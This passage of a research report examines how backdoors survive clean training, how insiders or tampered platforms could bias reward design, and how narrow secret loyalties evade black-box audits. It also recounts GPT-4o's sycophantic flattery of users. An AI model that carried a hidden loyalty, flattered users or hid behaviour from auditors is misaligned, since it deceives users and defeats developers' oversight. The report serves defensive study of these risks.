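A developer who sees no successful attacks after clean training can't tell from that alone whether the backdoor is gone, because it may still work, but rarely. If a model complies with none of 250 triggered requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker making 32 independent attempts would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. Sampling more responses per prompt would detect such a low rate.

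A backdoor can also be dormant: ordinary sampling doesn't reveal it, but some trace in the weights lets it return easily. The clearest evidence is when a backdoor returns without any new poisoned data. The models in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* stopped repeating the hostile phrase after pirate training, but the phrase came back when the team trained them to speak normally again. The new data could not have taught them the phrase, so it must have remained in the weights. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training, then reappeared as that training continued.

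If a backdoor returns only after training on new poisoned examples, the evidence that it survived is weaker, because the examples might have planted it again. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, addressed this by measuring how quickly models relearned a backdoor. They worked with poisoned LoRA adapters, mostly on small models, and tested a defence that deletes the direction in the weights most closely associated with a trigger. After the defence reduced attack success from 60.4% to zero, they fine-tuned the model on five poisoned examples.

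After one pass over those examples, the attack worked on 92% to 100% of triggered prompts for adapters treated with most of the existing defences. For a clean model with a new adapter, it worked on none after the first pass and 100% after the second, so testing only after the second pass would have missed the difference. The loss during the first pass also showed faster learning in the treated adapter, at 0.399 compared with 2.270 for the new one. If these are averages per token, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 67% and 10% for each token of the attacker's text. The losses are firmer evidence than the success rates, many of which are based on only 12 test prompts.

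The comparison model also has to go through the same clean training, because that training can make a backdoor harder to learn. Fu and Gao found that an adapter trained on harmless data reached only 41.7% after two passes over the five poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues similarly found that twenty poisoned examples planted a backdoor in Llama 8B when they came before the harmless data, but not after it. They infer that the harmless training made the backdoor harder to learn without fully erasing one that was already there, though they have no good explanation for this.

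Sanderson and colleagues did not measure relearning. To find out whether clean DPO had removed their backdoor, they could train a second copy of each model through the same stages without poison, then fine-tune both copies on the same few poisoned demonstrations. If the previously poisoned copy learned the behaviour faster, the backdoor had been dormant.

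## Which parts of reward design an insider could bias, and what would reveal it

The experiments on corrupted graders used small models and short runs, so the best evidence about deployed models comes from cases where a developer accidentally biased its own reward. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such cases.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This version was sycophantic and flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend, changed its system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

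OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. One added a reward term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

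Reward changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose the main reward puts an honest answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one, and two new terms each put the flattering answer 1 point ahead. If the developer adds one new term with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still wins by 0.2 points. If the developer adds both at that weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.1. OpenAI did not publish its weights or report retraining a model without the thumbs term, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that term contributed.

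OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched. It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

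The accident at OpenAI shows that an ordinary change to the reward can alter a deployed model and get through a large developer's review. It does not prove that sabotage is feasible. OpenAI's staff did not intend this result and failed to predict it. A saboteur would have the same difficulty predicting what a reward change will do, and would also need the change to serve a particular purpose.

### A reward that spread beyond its setting

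The second accident took much longer to explain. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase grew with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select.

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as responses without it. The personality's instructions to use playful language explained part of the difference. To find the other causes, OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with those words higher.

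OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a possible feedback loop in which a model learns to use a rewarded phrase, its responses become demonstrations for further training, and it becomes even more likely to use the phrase.

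OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it also had the habit of mentioning goblins. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI had promised a year earlier could not have caught this, because the habit was unrelated to agreeing with the user. The audit worked once staff knew which words to look for, which they learned from complaints and their own conversations with the model.

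### The parts of reward design

The table divides reward design into eight parts. OpenAI explains how it reviews a finished model but says little about who approves a change to the reward, so the likely reviewers are inferred from how developers divide the work.

| Part | Training samples it touches | Bias it could produce | What it could not produce | Likely reviewer | Check that would expose a change |
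|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines and rubrics | Every label or score that relies on them | A lean in length, tone, caution or treatment of a subject | Conduct that appears in none of the policy's responses | Data team and vendor | Score the same responses under the old and new wording, on more than one benchmark |
| Choice and adjudication of annotators | The chosen annotators' labels and all disputed pairs | One group's taste or politics on contested questions | Conduct that the policy never samples | Data team and vendor | Have a separate group relabel a random sample blind |
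| Filtering of preference data | Every pair, since the filter keeps or drops each one | A weak, missing or distorted lesson on some subject | Conduct that the policy never samples | Data engineers | Compare dropped and kept pairs by subject and label |
| Grader model and instructions | Every response in the run | Any preference the grader can apply to text | Conduct that the policy never samples | Reinforcement learning team | Rescore stored responses with both versions |
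| Weights among reward terms | Every response in the run | A new trade-off, such as agreeable over accurate | A preference for a quality that no term measures | Reinforcement learning team | Recompute which stored responses win, with all changes combined |
| Prompts and environments | All responses to the chosen prompts | Much practice in some situations and none in others | Conduct that even the chosen prompts fail to bring out | Data and reinforcement learning teams | Compare subjects and difficulty with the previous run |
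| KL strength and reference model | Every update | A larger effect from existing reward errors, or a pull towards the reference model's habits | A new preference, if the reference model is sound | Reinforcement learning team | Log the settings and verify the reference model's weights |
| Final checkpoint | None | More of a tendency that varies between saved versions | A behaviour that no saved version has | Launch reviewers | Fix the selection rule in advance and retest every candidate |

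An annotator who labels 2% of a dataset of 42,500 pairs controls 850 labels. An insider who writes the guidelines influences all 42,500, but only partly, because honest annotators still judge each pair. If annotators disagree on a fifth of the pairs, the adjudicator who settles the disputes decides 8,500 labels, four times the number that Rando and Tramèr falsified in their smallest successful universal attack. Either decision may be defensible on a close pair, so a reviewer has to look for a pattern across many decisions.

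ChatGPT users who click the thumbs buttons are annotators too. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a malicious user who can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers. To test how much such feedback could change a model in the best case, they first placed 200 chosen examples directly in a training set of 2,000. Their 7-billion-parameter model then picked the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. They report that feedback from hundreds of interactions through the ordinary interface can also plant false claims. A developer who adds user feedback to the reward therefore has to check both the source of the ratings and their weight.

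A filter can distort a preference even if every label is honest. Suppose that on some subject 80 annotators in 100 pick the better response and 20 pick the worse one. By the formula for reward models given earlier, the score gap that best fits these labels is 1.4 points in favour of the better response. If a filter drops half of the correct labels and none of the mistaken ones, the gap falls to 0.7. If it drops four-fifths of the correct labels, the mistaken ones outnumber them by 20 to 16, and the reward model learns to favour the worse response. Someone who inspected the remaining pairs one at a time would find only ordinary disagreement. They could discover the problem by examining the dropped pairs, which is a good reason to keep them.

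Adding a reward term can weaken an existing one, even if the existing term's weight stays the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. Adding an uncorrelated term that varies as much as the first raises that standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the first term's contribution falls to 71% of what it was. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used GRPO for GPT-4o, but this is one way a new signal could weaken a primary one.

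The KL coefficient, $\beta$, doesn't favor any particular response, but it can determine whether a small error in the reward matters. In the earlier two-response example, a reward gap of 0.35 points was enough to raise the probability of the butter answer from 0.1% to about 50% when $\beta=0.05$, but only to 3% when $\beta=0.1$. A lower coefficient also allows more drift, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier work in which the true quality of responses declined predictably as a policy moved away from its starting point.

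Of the eight parts of reward design, choosing the final checkpoint gives an insider the least influence. If ten checkpoints vary randomly in how often they praise a company, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the one that praises it most would be about 3 points above the average. Checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

Prompts need the closest attention because they determine how often the policy brings up a subject that a biased grader favours. If an insider alters both the prompts and the grader, a review of the grader alone would miss the changes to the prompts.

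### Tampered training software

Many developers train models with software that someone else maintains. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a platform that alters a user's preference data before training. If the data includes a subject that interests the attacker, the platform reverses some of the labels on that subject, so the data can be corrupted even when the user and annotators have done nothing wrong.

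Entezami and Naseh tested this on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's data, a quarter of which involved hate speech. Reversing a quarter of those labels, or about 390 pairs, lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 63.7% and another's from 66.7% to 65.6%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily attribute such drops to chance. They then trained three versions of GPT-2 with PPO and scored their answers with a reward model trained on the original labels, and the scores shifted even at the lowest level of poisoning.

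The shift is hard to interpret because Entezami and Naseh show how the scores were distributed but not how often the models produced hate speech. In the largest model, with 762 million parameters, the scores moved towards zero instead of clearly falling. Reversing a quarter of the labels on a subject should only weaken the reward model's preference, whereas reversing all of them makes the subject itself act as a trigger.

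The experiment supports the modest conclusion that data delivered clean may not be clean when it is used in training. One check that takes little compute is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from secret changes, propose rehashing stored datasets periodically. To catch a tampered platform, the developer would have to use separate software to rehash the data that reaches the reward model.

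### Safeguards and their costs

**Provenance records** show where each piece of training material came from and who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne propose logging every filter and transformation, and recording which model wrote each synthetic example. Their fullest version would also save the model's weights and other details at every training step, which they expect to create major storage problems. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes, so saving them at 10,000 steps would take about 20,000 terabytes.

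Records of the reward take up little space. Rubrics, weights and grader instructions are short texts, and 10 million responses of 1,000 tokens each would take up roughly 40 gigabytes. If the developer also stores the score from each reward term, staff can later check which term favoured a suspicious habit. OpenAI's goblin audit is evidence that this works when the bias is accidental, but using tamper-proof records to defend against insiders is still only a proposal.

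**Two-person review.** Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve dataset changes, filter updates and model deployment. The same rule could cover rubrics and reward weights, though it is only a proposal. Reading a change may not be enough to spot a bias. In the rubric experiments by Ding and colleagues, human raters preferred the biased wording to the original. A second reviewer would learn more from a list of stored responses whose ranking the change reversed. Review would delay every adjustment, and Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They also note that senior executives can often override security controls, so the rule protects little if one person can waive it.

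Another suggested check is to test filters with known bad examples. If a filter lets through examples it used to catch, someone may have altered it. This test takes little effort, but it covers only the kinds of example the tester thought to include.

**Independently built reward models.** In experiments, Rando and Tramèr, like Entezami and Naseh, detected the effects of poisoned rewards by scoring the policy's answers with a second reward model that they knew was clean. To be similarly confident that a second model was clean, a developer would need separate annotators, instructions and software, which could nearly double the cost of preference data. Using several judges with one shared rubric is cheaper, but it gave little protection in Ding and colleagues' tests.

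Two reward models can disagree even if nobody has tampered with either. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* notes that reward models with the same training data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text. Before treating disagreement as evidence of tampering, the developer has to measure how often untampered reward models disagree.

**Retraining without a suspect source** gives the most direct evidence of cause. The developer removes one reward term, vendor or group of prompts, repeats the training and checks whether the behaviour returns. Researchers routinely use such controls, but neither of OpenAI's accounts reports one. The main obstacle is chance variation between runs. If the rate of a behaviour varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the developer needs about eight runs with the source and eight without it for a 5-point difference to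 equal two standard errors. Training a leading model sixteen times would be prohibitively expensive. Repeating only the last stage, or using a smaller model, costs less but may not reproduce the effect.

**Comparing policies before and after a change.** This takes the least work of the five, because it requires only sampling. About 2,300 responses from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the rate of some behavior, at the usual 5% significance level. Banerjee and Aarne call a consistent political bias straightforward to detect, since an evaluator can ask about political subjects repeatedly. That requires the evaluator to know which subject to ask about. Developers already make such comparisons, but they can miss changes they don't measure. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o on many measures but had none for sycophancy, and the sycophantic version reached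 the public even though the behavior was broad and needed no trigger.

### Whether an insider could instil a hidden loyalty

A biased rubric might make a model wordier or more agreeable. Some researchers fear a worse outcome, a secret loyalty, in which the model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders a moderately likely source of attacks on a model's integrity. Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak. The most severe version in their report is a model that works out for itself how to serve its patron, without needing a trigger. They believe current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may acquire both soon.

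Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, argues that the danger could grow once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors and pass the loyalty on. The note recommends that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, audit the finished model and prevent anyone from swapping it for another. Its author suspects that leading companies currently rely on the audits alone.

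The closest experiment used demonstrations instead of rewards. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit a particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. In new conversations that met this condition, models of every size encouraged the user to act about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the condition was absent, and at most 1% when acting would benefit a different politician.

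Audits based only on the models' answers performed poorly. Five standard methods found nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, and even then the best method succeeded in only 17% of 30 attempts. The Forethought author guessed that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's result counts against that guess for loyalties that appear only in rare circumstances, though a model that pursued its patron's interests all the time would give auditors more to find.

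Their experiment also shows how hard it is to make a loyalty generalize as intended. They trained one model only on examples of loyal behaviour, without contrasting cases. It acted for the wrong politician in 19% of tests, mostly for politicians who resembled the right one, and it acted in 22% of tests where the condition was absent. It seems to have learned a loyalty to a type of politician. Adding contrasting cases fixed this, but the full training set held 60,237 conversations, whereas an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger needed fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up. Even then, the loyalty produced only one kind of response in one kind of situation, both of which the researchers had specified beforehand.

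A reward is a less precise tool for this purpose. Suppose a corrupted grader favours answers that praise a company. A policy could score higher by caring about the company's interests, mentioning its name whenever possible or being cheerful about large firms in general. The grader scores only the text, so it can't distinguish between these unless the training prompts include situations where they lead to different answers. The goblin case shows the same imprecision in a deployed model, where a reward confined to one personality also changed the others.

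Reward gives an insider only imprecise control over a model's behaviour, which protects against some attacks more than others. An insider who wants a model to look after one person's interests in unforeseen situations needs a degree of control that nobody has demonstrated. Getting a model to mention a product more favourably takes much less control, and the grader experiments by Draganov and colleagues suggest that a reward can achieve it. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the poisoning methods that produce a simple bias today could produce a scheming loyalist in a more capable model. More capable models may well infer an attacker's intention more accurately, but this is still conjecture.

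Poisoned demonstrations and corrupted rewards also leave different evidence. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of the training conversations for suspicious content, and report that it identified poisoned examples even when they were only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher fractions. With a corrupted reward, there may be no poisoned conversations to find before training starts. The evidence would be in the grader's instructions, the choice of prompts and the scores given to the policy's own responses, so a company that discards those records would have little to inspect even if it tracks its training data.

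Auditors can narrow the search by listing the people and organisations most likely to benefit and testing the model for bias towards each by name. They would also need to run the same tests on a model without the suspect training, for comparison. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the condition, it drew loyal-looking behaviour from their smallest trained model in 40% of 20 attempts, and from the untrained original in 70%.
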